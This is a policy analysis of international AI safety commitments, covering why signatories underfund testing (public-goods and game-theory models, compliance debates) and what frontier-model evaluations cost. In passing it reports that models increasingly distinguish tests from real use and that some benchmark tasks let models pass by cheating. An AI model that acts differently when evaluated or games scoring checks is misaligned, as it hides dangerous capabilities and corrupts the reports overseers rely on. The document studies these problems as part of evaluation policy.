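# Funding and Implementing International AI Safety Standards and Shared Evaluation Commitments

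## What governments and developers have agreed to, and what carrying it out takes

International AI safety commitments are promises by governments and AI developers about how they will build, test and report on advanced AI systems. Governments have made them through the OECD, UNESCO, the G7, the United Nations and a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023. Large developers have made them to the White House and, in 2024, at the Seoul summit. Almost all of these promises are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

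Texts of this kind are usually called soft law, meaning agreed principles, codes or recommendations with no legal penalty for non-compliance. They still carry some weight. The OECD, which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, explains in the notes to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its Recommendations are not legally binding but represent a "political commitment", and that it expects adherents to do their best.

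Endorsement is the public act of agreement, such as signing a declaration or joining a code. Implementation is the funded, staffed and checkable work of carrying out what the signatories endorsed. A party's compliance cost is what it spends or forgoes to do that work. This includes salaries, computing time and fees. It also includes delay, such as when a developer holds back a finished model for a month of tests, even if nobody charges for the tests.

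Many of the promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in a bank's software. An audit is an independent check of whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. An auditor might check whether the developer ran the tests it claimed to run and whether it acted on the results.

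### The main texts and bodies

- OECD AI Principles (May 2019). Adherents agree to promote five principles, among them transparency and accountability, and to follow five recommendations on national policy. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024, and Digital Watch, in *OECD updates its AI Principles*, counted 47 adherents at the later revision, including the EU.
- UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (November 2021). All 193 member states adopted this non-binding text, the UK and China included, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* (2021). Each state is responsible for applying it at home and for reporting on progress, as UNESCO's chief explained in UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).
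- White House voluntary commitments (July and September 2023). Seven companies promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), to guard unreleased models against theft and to publish safety reports. Eight more firms joined on 12 September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
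- G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023). The G7 governments called on organisations that build advanced AI to take eleven actions, including independent external testing before release. They left the monitoring tools for later, according to the text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.
- Bletchley Declaration (November 2023). Twenty-eight countries and the EU, with New Zealand following a year later, affirmed that frontier developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, testing included. The text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
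- Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024). Sixteen developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, meaning policies on how they will measure and limit severe risks, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds set in advance. More developers had joined by February 2025, as the UK government recorded on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
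- The Network (November 2024). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links AI testing institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, from nine countries and the EU. It was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until its members met in San Diego in 2025 and changed the name; the UK then became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.
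- UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (August 2025). Member states created by consensus a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue produces no binding outputs, as the civil society group Global Partners Digital explains in *UN AI Governance*.

The OECD, G7, Bletchley and Seoul texts and the July 2023 White House commitments do not specify any sum of money. The closest they come is an OECD recommendation that governments "should consider" long-term public investment in research and a Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" for developers' internal governance.

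### From signature to result

A written commitment has to go through roughly eight steps before anyone outside can see a result, and different parties pay for different steps. The payers listed below are the usual ones, but every step has exceptions.

| Step | What it takes | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | Negotiators, a host, a secretariat | The host government or the organisation's members |
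| Responsible body | An office or team with the task in its remit | The national budget; for an internal team, the developer |
| Budget | Money that lasts beyond the launch year | Finance ministries, developers, occasionally foundations |
| Test method | Researchers who settle what to measure and how | Testing institutes and standards participants, largely in staff time |
| Access to the model | Accounts, computing, engineers' help, time before release | Mostly the developer |
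| The work itself | Testers, subject experts, computing | The testing institute, or a developer that hires an outside evaluator |
| Published report | Drafting, security review, legal review | The tester and the developer |
| Consequence for failure | A regulator, a court or a buyer who can refuse | Taxpayers, where a law exists; under soft law usually nobody |

A government can fund an institute generously and still depend on a developer to provide access to its models, at a cost to the developer that appears in no public budget.

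### One promise, step by step

The clearest statement of the promise to have outsiders test frontier models before release is in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten named companies, agreed to the text on the second day of the Bletchley summit. They accepted that external tests of potentially harmful capabilities should take place both before and after deployment. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but is not on this shorter list of participants.

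Such promises differ in which models they cover. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), companies limited their model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, every later flagship is covered, but if it means the day of release, only a model that beats all its rivals is. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) instead compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced, so it covers a company's new flagship even if a rival's model is stronger. On the release-day reading, neither version covers a cheaper model that is weaker than one its maker already has.

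The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its own o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks. The argument is hard to fault on the wording of the Seoul definition, even for readers who dislike it.

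If a model is in scope, someone must test it. At Bletchley, developers accepted responsibility for devising and conducting safety tests, while governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate models developed in their own countries. The UK gave this task to a new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI). The other governments did not have to create anything. They planned to invest in public testing capability "depending on their circumstances", which would allow them to spend nothing.

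Testing also requires an agreed method. The governments at Bletchley planned to work towards shared methodologies and, "in due course", shared standards. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first best-practice document, completed in July 2026, some 32 months later. The document covers automated evaluations that use existing tests. According to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, it excludes red-teaming, tests of models acting as agents, and uplift studies (experiments on how much a model helps a person do something, such as a dangerous laboratory task). This is a serious gap because the White House signatories promised to do red-teaming and the G7 governments recommended it. An outside tester who wants to red-team a model still has to settle the method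 without a common text from the Network, and a developer who dislikes the result has more room to dispute it.

Testers can do little pre-deployment testing without access to the model, even if they have a budget and a method. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their systems to pre-deployment testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK institute the agreed access. The published Bletchley testing statement does not contain the word "access" and sets no deadline for providing it.

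Testing can then happen too late or be too limited. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", as Nolan reported. TIME reported that Google had shared the model with the British institute only after release. If the commitments are read as a promise of external testing before release, Google failed to keep them, at least with this tester. It is much less clear that Google broke the text agreed in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy held by the policy archive AGORA, commits developers to assess risks before deployment, but to consider results from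 external evaluations only "as appropriate".

Superficial testing is harder to spot than late testing. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise to first identify the decision the test will inform, then begin with light tests and go deeper only where those show a signal. This is sensible, but it means that "an outsider tested the model" can describe very different amounts of work. Testing has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

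Google published a short model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model, about three weeks after making Gemini 2.5 Pro available as a "preview". The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would have included a public preview. They also asked it to name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests. The Seoul signatories had promised less. They agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a developer could keep that promise by stating that none did. They may also withhold information that is commercially sensitive to a degree disproportionate to the benefit of publishing it. The Canadian government sets a higher bar for evaluators in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which advises them to publish enough for others to understand and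 trust a result.

The consequences for Google were an open letter and some bad press. The Seoul text gives nobody the authority to rule on whether a signatory has kept its word, so the disagreement between Google and the lawmakers over whether it had done so was left unresolved. In 2024, Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

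### Three kinds of shortfall

When a promised test does not happen, the reason is usually one of three, and they call for different remedies.

A country may sincerely endorse a testing commitment but lack the means to carry it out, because it has few specialists and little computing power. The Bletchley participants had such cases in mind when they said they would look, "as appropriate", to support testing capabilities in developing countries.

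A shortfall of will occurs when a party has the money to carry out a commitment but prefers not to. It may want to avoid the expense, but it may instead want to avoid delaying a launch, leaking a secret, or publishing an embarrassing result when a rival did not have to publish one.

The text did not specify what had to be paid for. Nobody can budget for external evaluation "as appropriate", because the phrase does not establish how many models to evaluate, which tests to run, how much access to give evaluators, or when the work is due.

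A rough way to tell whether a commitment has stalled for lack of means, lack of will or unclear wording is to imagine that a donor offers to cover the cash cost of the promised work. If the party lacked means, it would start the work. If it lacked will, it would refuse the money, or take it and find another reason to wait. If the wording was unclear, the donor would not know how much to give.

Real cases are harder to classify, partly because the explanation can differ for each party involved. A testing institute with too few staff lacks means, but the government that set its budget may have had other priorities. Lack of money does not plausibly explain why Google published a model card late. The remaining explanations are lack of will and loose wording, and the public record is not enough to tell them apart. The company may have preferred to launch first and report later, and the text it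 had signed was loose enough that it could do so and still maintain that it had kept its promise.

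## Why parties sign and then do not pay

A government can sincerely want frontier models tested, sign a declaration that calls for testing, and still have a good reason not to pay for it. Economists explain this with the idea of a public good. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) extends Olson's 1965 argument about groups of individuals to groups of states. The paper defines a good as public if nobody can feasibly stop non-payers from benefiting, or if supplying it to one member of a group makes it available to the rest at little or no extra cost. Its main example is NATO, where forces that deter an attack on one ally help protect the others.

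A reliable method for testing whether an AI model can help someone break into a bank's computers is close to a pure public good. Once one government has paid to develop and publish it, every other government can use it. Test results are less of a public good, because a government can choose which partners to share them with.

### Shared testing among ten governments

Suppose one unit of shared testing costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of ten governments. (These numbers, and those for the two developers below, are illustrative.) A government that pays alone spends 10 on something worth 3 to it, so it loses 7. The group gets 30 for 10, a gain of 20. But each government compares the full cost with its own benefit, so none pays.

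A conditional deal can solve this. If each government agrees to pay 1 on condition that all the others do, each gets 3 and gains 2. A government that refuses ends the deal and loses that gain, so it has a reason to pay. But this works only if the others would really abandon the deal. If one government drops out, the other nine could split the bill at about 1.11 each and still gain about 1.89. A government that expects them to split the bill will hold out and get its 3 for nothing.

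Now suppose that one of the ten parties values the unit at 12, perhaps because it has more banks to protect. It pays the full cost of 10 for a net gain of 2, and the other nine benefit without paying. Olson and Zeckhauser made the same point with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much defence as it wants, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none. The fuller version of their model treats free defence as extra income, part of which an ally can spend on more defence. This makes the split less extreme, but the larger ally still pays more than its share.

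Having one big payer also leaves the group with too little testing. Suppose a second unit costs another 10 and is worth 7 to the large government and 2 to each of the other nine. The unit would give the group 25 in value for a cost of 10, but nobody buys it because no single member values it at 10. In general, each member stops buying when its own value for one more unit falls to the unit's cost. The group would do best to continue until the members' combined value for one more unit falls to that cost.

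Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was to split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to each member's benefit from it. Here the large government would pay 2.8 and each of the other nine would pay 0.8, and all ten would be better off.

They checked the theory against NATO's budgets. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but leaves a lot unexplained. Portugal, the second-smallest economy of the 14, spent 7.7% because it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola.

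The better evidence is from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, which members paid for by negotiated percentages. There the pattern reversed, and smaller economies tended to spend a larger share of their income than big ones (a correlation of −0.54). The theory predicts this when members share the cost of each extra unit. It isn't a clean test, though, because the facilities were in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them, so some of the smaller members were also paying for something they would own.

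Both cases suggest that governments pay more readily when they get a benefit that other countries don't. A national testing institute gives a government trained staff and direct dealings with developers. So a government that refuses to contribute to a common fund may still spend a lot on its own institute, and some of that spending will help other countries.

Parties can sign in good faith and still not pay. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that international organisations would undersupply public goods even if their members agreed completely, and that urging small members to pay a "fair" share would not work, because paying little was in their national interest. If they are right, a unanimous declaration in favour of AI testing is weak evidence that anyone will fund it.

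### Two competing developers

A developer that stops to test may also lose business to a competitor that doesn't. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to have outsiders test a new model before release. The table gives the first developer's result, with its rival's in brackets.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 2 (2) | −6 (8) |
| Developer skips | 8 (−6) | 0 (0) |

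If the rival tests, the developer gets 8 by skipping and 2 by testing. If the rival skips, it gets 0 by skipping and −6 by testing. Skipping is better by 6 in both cases, so both developers skip and get 0, even though each would get 2 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty for skipping makes testing the better choice, whatever the rival does, if it is larger than 6. With a penalty of 7, a developer whose rival tests gets 1 by skipping and 2 by testing. If the rival skips, it gets −7 by skipping and −6 by testing. With a penalty of 5, skipping is still better in both cases, so the penalty lowers developers' profits without changing their choice. If a regulator catches only half of those who skip, the penalty has to be above 12, assuming that developers care only about the average result.

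Paying for the tests does little if most of what developers lose by testing is business. Suppose the evaluator's fee accounts for only 1 of the 6, and the other 5 is business lost by launching later than a rival. A donor who covers the fee reduces the advantage of skipping to 5, and both developers still skip. A donor could instead pay each developer more than 6 to test, but this would cost over 12 in every round, for a joint gain of 4 to the developers plus any safety benefit to the public. A penalty that is large and credible enough costs developers nothing if they all comply, although someone still has to pay the regulator.

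Repeated dealings can sometimes replace a regulator. Suppose the two developers keep releasing models, and each will stop testing for good if the other ever skips. A developer that keeps testing gets 2 every round, while one that skips gets 8 once and 0 from then on. Testing is the better choice only if the developer values each round more than three quarters as much as the one before. A developer that expects the next release to decide who wins the market will not value later rounds that highly. The arrangement also fails if a developer can't tell whether the other tested.

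The game may be an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each developer will test if it is sure enough that the other will. Suppose that large customers refuse to buy an untested model when a tested one is available, so that a developer that skips testing while its rival tests gets 1 instead of 8. It now prefers to test when its rival does, because testing brings 2, but it still prefers to skip if its rival skips. With these numbers, it will test if it puts the chance of its rival testing above about 86%, because the extra gain of 1 from testing together then outweighs the risk of losing 6 by testing alone. Developers in this game need proof of each other's testing, such as dated reports from outside testers, and fines are unnecessary.

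### The dispute over compliance

In the 1990s, two groups of scholars disagreed about whether agreements mainly need penalties or mainly need clarity and help. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assumed that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They acknowledged that nobody can prove this with statistics, or prove the opposite view that states comply only when it suits them, but they defended the assumption as useful. They argued that officials follow the rule because they don't have time to weigh the pros and cons again every day. States also help to write the treaties they join, so the text partly reflects their interests, and officials feel obliged to obey a rule that their country has accepted.

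On this view, most failures are not deliberate. Chayes and Chayes named three common causes: ambiguous wording, limited capacity, and the time needed for the social and economic changes a treaty aims to bring about. Negotiators who can't agree often settle on wording that each side can read in its own way. A state can then take a position that favours it without acting in bad faith, and usually no court has compulsory power to decide who is right. The disagreement between British lawmakers and Google over the Seoul commitments looks much like this kind of dispute.

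The point about capacity also applies well to AI. A ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere is easy for any government to obey, because it only has to refrain from testing. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions is much harder to keep, because the government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors, scientific judgement and money. External testing of frontier models is closer to the emissions case, since governments mostly have to work through private companies.

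Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties but disputed what this shows. They imagined a school board member who attends concerts to find out whether budget cuts have harmed the school orchestras. She hears few wrong notes and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not realizing that the orchestras with less rehearsal time switched to easier pieces. States also choose which agreements they enter, and they may avoid those they would be tempted to break.

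Downs and colleagues therefore proposed looking at an agreement's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that many well-kept agreements were shallow. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, for example, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was not building any. Chayes and Chayes cited a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy that found only 40 interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to comply. The number may be low because the United States is good at keeping its word, or because it seldom makes inconvenient commitments.

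They argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their model, two countries each start with a 100% tariff and punish cheating by suspending cooperation for a time. A 5% tariff cut needs a threatened suspension of two periods, and even the threat of permanent suspension supports a cut of only about 37%. The cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment doesn't have to be fair or proportionate to the harm. The threshold of 6 for the two developers follows from the same reasoning.

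Both sides could cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. It then required separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive. Supporters of the Chayes view pointed to transparency, since inspectors can check a tank far more easily than they can catch a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues replied that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Easier inspection and the threat of detention came together, so the case can't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that a promise should be easy to check and that somebody should be able to refuse entry. A dated test report would meet the first condition for an AI model, but the Seoul text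 gives nobody the power to refuse entry.

Downs and colleagues also conceded that some deep cuts in nuclear weapons around the end of the cold war had no enforcement provisions, although they doubted that these cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system was collapsing. They accepted that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They admitted that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are rare among the agreements that matter, and that this is hard to settle because nobody can observe payoffs directly.

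For AI commitments, the most useful lesson from Downs and colleagues is that a compliance score means little without an estimate of what the developer would have done anyway. A developer that already had outsiders attack its models, and then promises to keep doing so, will have a perfect record without having changed anything. Downs and colleagues suggested using either the situation on the day of signing or the trend before it as the baseline. Both are crude, but better than nothing.

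### The case for soft law

Governments keep choosing texts without penalties, which may seem odd if penalties matter so much. Guzman (2003), a legal scholar, wrote that states can make a promise more credible by writing it as a formal treaty, accepting mandatory dispute resolution, and setting up monitoring. Each of these makes the consequences of breaking the promise worse for the state. States that choose soft law give up the formal treaty, and often the other two as well. Scholars had not reached a consensus about soft law when Guzman and Meyer (2010) published *International Soft Law*, but there are some good reasons to choose it.

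One reason governments choose soft law is speed. The UN Conference on the Law of the Sea negotiated for more than ten years, and then a new American administration rejected the result. If governments took that long to agree on rules for frontier models, developers would have replaced those models before the rules were finished. Soft law is easier to agree on because a government gives up less control over its own affairs, and because parties with quite different interests can accept the same loose text.

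Flexibility matters most when nobody knows yet what the right rule is. A state that fears being stuck with a bad rule may refuse a binding one but agree to try a voluntary one and revise it later. Precise rules also have drawbacks. Chayes and Chayes pointed out that detail creates loopholes, as it does in tax codes, and can leave a text that only a few experts understand. The early AI texts are too vague in their promises about testing and too precise in their definitions of a frontier model, which leave some new models out.

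Defenders of soft law also hope that it will lead to firmer commitments. Chayes and Chayes similarly argued that loose treaties may be the start of more serious attention to a problem, though critics often dismiss them as the lowest common denominator. In the ozone negotiations, for example, governments and international agencies held a first policy meeting in 1977, adopted a general convention in 1985, signed a protocol with specific controls in 1987 and tightened it in 1990. Downs and colleagues were less encouraged by this example, citing research which found that the protocol largely formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. Even so, parties that have agreed on definitions and reporting will find it easier to negotiate a binding rule later.

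I expect soft law to work best where the parties are in an assurance game, and the two-developer example is helpful here.

A public promise backed by dated reports may give each developer enough confidence to test. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer still gains 6 more by skipping testing than by doing it, even with the same promise, and both can sign and then skip.

### Adoption on paper

An organisation can also adopt a policy because outsiders expect one, without changing its everyday work. Sociologists call this decoupling. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged something similar among states, particularly in human rights, where a government may join an agreement to appease a constituency at home or abroad with little intention of carrying it out. They thought such wilful violations were uncommon.

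In an AI company, decoupling might mean having a well-written frontier safety framework that the people who set release dates never consult. This differs from free riding because the company does pay for the framework, the committee and the annual report, all of which outsiders can see. More funding could improve these documents without changing release decisions.

### What each account predicts

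Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raised the further possibility that overseers may be unable to judge the systems they oversee. Rost compared six arrangements, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to frontier developers' voluntary commitments, and suggested that disclosure helps less as systems become more capable than their overseers. But the voluntary commitments combined some of the most capable systems with the weakest institutional design, so the comparison can't show which of the two made disclosure less helpful. It also relies on one analyst's ratings, and Rost offered the patterns only as hypotheses.

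| Account | What it predicts for AI commitments | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (Olson and Zeckhauser) | A few large states pay for most shared testing, and the total stays below what members say they want, unless they split the cost of each addition | Small states pay an equal or larger share of their income into shared testing, with no cost-sharing rule and no special benefit to themselves |
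| Prisoner's dilemma between developers | Developers cut tests that would delay a launch, even if someone else pays the fee | Developers keep testing while a close rival openly skips, with no penalty in prospect |
| Assurance between developers | Developers test once they have good evidence that their rivals do | Developers have that evidence and still skip |
| Ambiguity, capacity and time (Chayes and Chayes) | Failures cluster around vague texts, poorly resourced signatories and recent promises | Well-resourced signatories keep missing clear promises with reasonable deadlines |
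| Shallow agreements (Downs and colleagues) | Signatories keep promises that match what they already did, and break costly ones unless penalties rise with the cost | Signatories repeatedly keep a promise that costs them a lot, with no penalty in prospect |
| Soft law as a first step | Later texts become more precise as parties learn, and some become binding | Parties sign equally vague texts year after year, although testing methods have improved |
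| Decoupling | Policies and committees multiply while release decisions stay the same | Internal records show that a framework stopped or delayed a release that managers wanted |
| Capability gap (Rost) | Oversight weakens as models improve, even where overseers have money and legal powers | Well-designed oversight remains strong for the most capable models |

A broken promise usually fits several of these explanations. If a small country signs a testing commitment and never opens an institute, imagining that a donor offers to fund one can help show why. The country was free riding if it would refuse the money because the British or American institute already tests the same models.

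For a late report like Google's, a better test is to rewrite the promise so that the report is due on the day of release. If vague wording was the problem, reports should start to arrive on time. If the developer was racing, it will keep publishing late until a late report hurts it more than a delayed release would. Under decoupling, the report may well arrive on time, so an outsider who checks only the date would think the developer had kept its promise. To detect decoupling, someone would have to find out whether a bad result could still have stopped the launch.

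## What testing and auditing a frontier model costs

There is no standard price for testing a frontier model. Computing bills are public for many individual tests, but testers seldom itemise their staff time, and the developer bears part of the cost itself. A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

C = F + yU + n(E + kR + X + D)

F is the cost a tester hopes to pay only once, for writing the test tasks, timing skilled people on them, and equipping any laboratory or secure computer room. U is the annual cost of upkeep, and y is the number of years the test stays in use. The costs in brackets recur for each of the n models tested. E is the cost of staff time spent getting access to a model and drawing out its full ability. R is the computing cost of one pass through the test, and k is the number of passes. X is the pay of expert testers and the people who analyse the results. D is the cost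 to the developer of its engineers' time and any delay to the release.

Countries can share F and U fairly easily. The costs in brackets are harder to share, and they grow with every new model.

### Writing the tasks and timing people

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has had to keep revising its main test. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. In January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which meant that in under a year it had removed or changed 40% of the original 170. Most of the removals and changes dealt with tasks that were confusing, had scoring errors or let a model pass by cheating. By May, METR warned that measurements above 16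 hours were unreliable even with the new set.

Specialist tasks need specialists to write them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a set of unsolved mathematics problems, each with a custom checking program, and the set's main cost is paying mathematicians. Epoch sells access to the checking programs to help fund more problems, and so far OpenAI is the only buyer.

Cybersecurity tests may also need expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost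 $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of running the models.

Timing people on tasks is slow because many attempts fail, and only successful ones count towards a task's human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used more than 800 timed attempts by professionals, totalling 2,529 hours, for the first version of METR's test. On the two suites with longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

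The January 2026 version has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR's announcement doesn't explain why, but the success rate suggests a reason. If about half of attempts fail, and failures last as long as successes, getting one usable time for an eight-hour task takes about 16 hours of an expert's work. Getting one for each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 400 hours.

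At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $40,000, which isn't much for an organisation that has already paid for 2,529 hours. It is probably harder to find people with the right skills who can spend a day or more on one task and complete it. People may also fail longer tasks more often, which would increase the hours needed. The gap matters because these tasks separate the strongest models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729.

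### Computing and a model's full ability

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence of safety if the tester set the model up badly or stopped it too soon. METR first tries each model on a small set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then runs each task in the main test six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious successes for cheating, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

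Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős shows how much a spending limit can affect the result. It consists of 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, drawn from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture and stopped each attempt at $300 of computing or 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

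With a limit of $300 each, 68 attempts would cost at most $20,400, and Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. The Astra run cost more because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software tracked spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572, which suggests a total of about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405.

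They also made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at a total computing cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, solved nothing. If these had been dangerous tasks, a tester who kept to one attempt and $300 would have reported two abilities and missed three that attackers, who don't have to keep to that limit, might have found.

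Even this test will need upkeep. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI (2026), and later models may learn the answers in training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes dropping any problem solved before a model's training data ends, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves fewer problems.

Computing costs also change from year to year, rising or falling depending on what a tester wants to know. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with results on science, mathematics and programming tests. It found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Both can happen at once. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a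 slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

If those trends continue, a test that costs $10,000 on today's best model would cost $30,000 to $180,000 on next year's, while matching today's score would cost only $1,000 to $2,000. The falling cost of matching a score helps testers, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse a model, since an ability that is expensive to draw out this year may be cheap the next. The rising trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, so it can help with rough budgeting but is a poor basis for a long forecast.

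*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, collects the computing and grading costs of many tests, including those below.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One AI agent on 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
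| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests | About $40,000 |

The wide ranges come partly from the choice of scaffold. On one web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

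The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for a single pass. Eight passes would cost about $320,000, but they would show how consistently models succeed. On a customer-service test, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when testers required consistent success over eight runs. Testers can cut a simple question-and-answer test to a hundredth of its size and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, which take many steps to finish a task, the best savings so far are a factor of 2 to 3.5.

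### Laboratory trials

Some questions need human subjects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other half had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe.

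The trial offered 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. They worked in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels. The researchers needed an independent statistician to assign the groups, approval from an ethics board and advice from biosecurity experts. Two couriers carried the samples so that assessors could not tell which group each sample came from. Staff at six AI developers helped with design and operations, an in-kind contribution with no published value.

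Three funders paid for the work, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. Participants received hourly pay, but the paper's account of recruitment and funding gives neither the rate nor a total budget. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would have totaled about $450,000.

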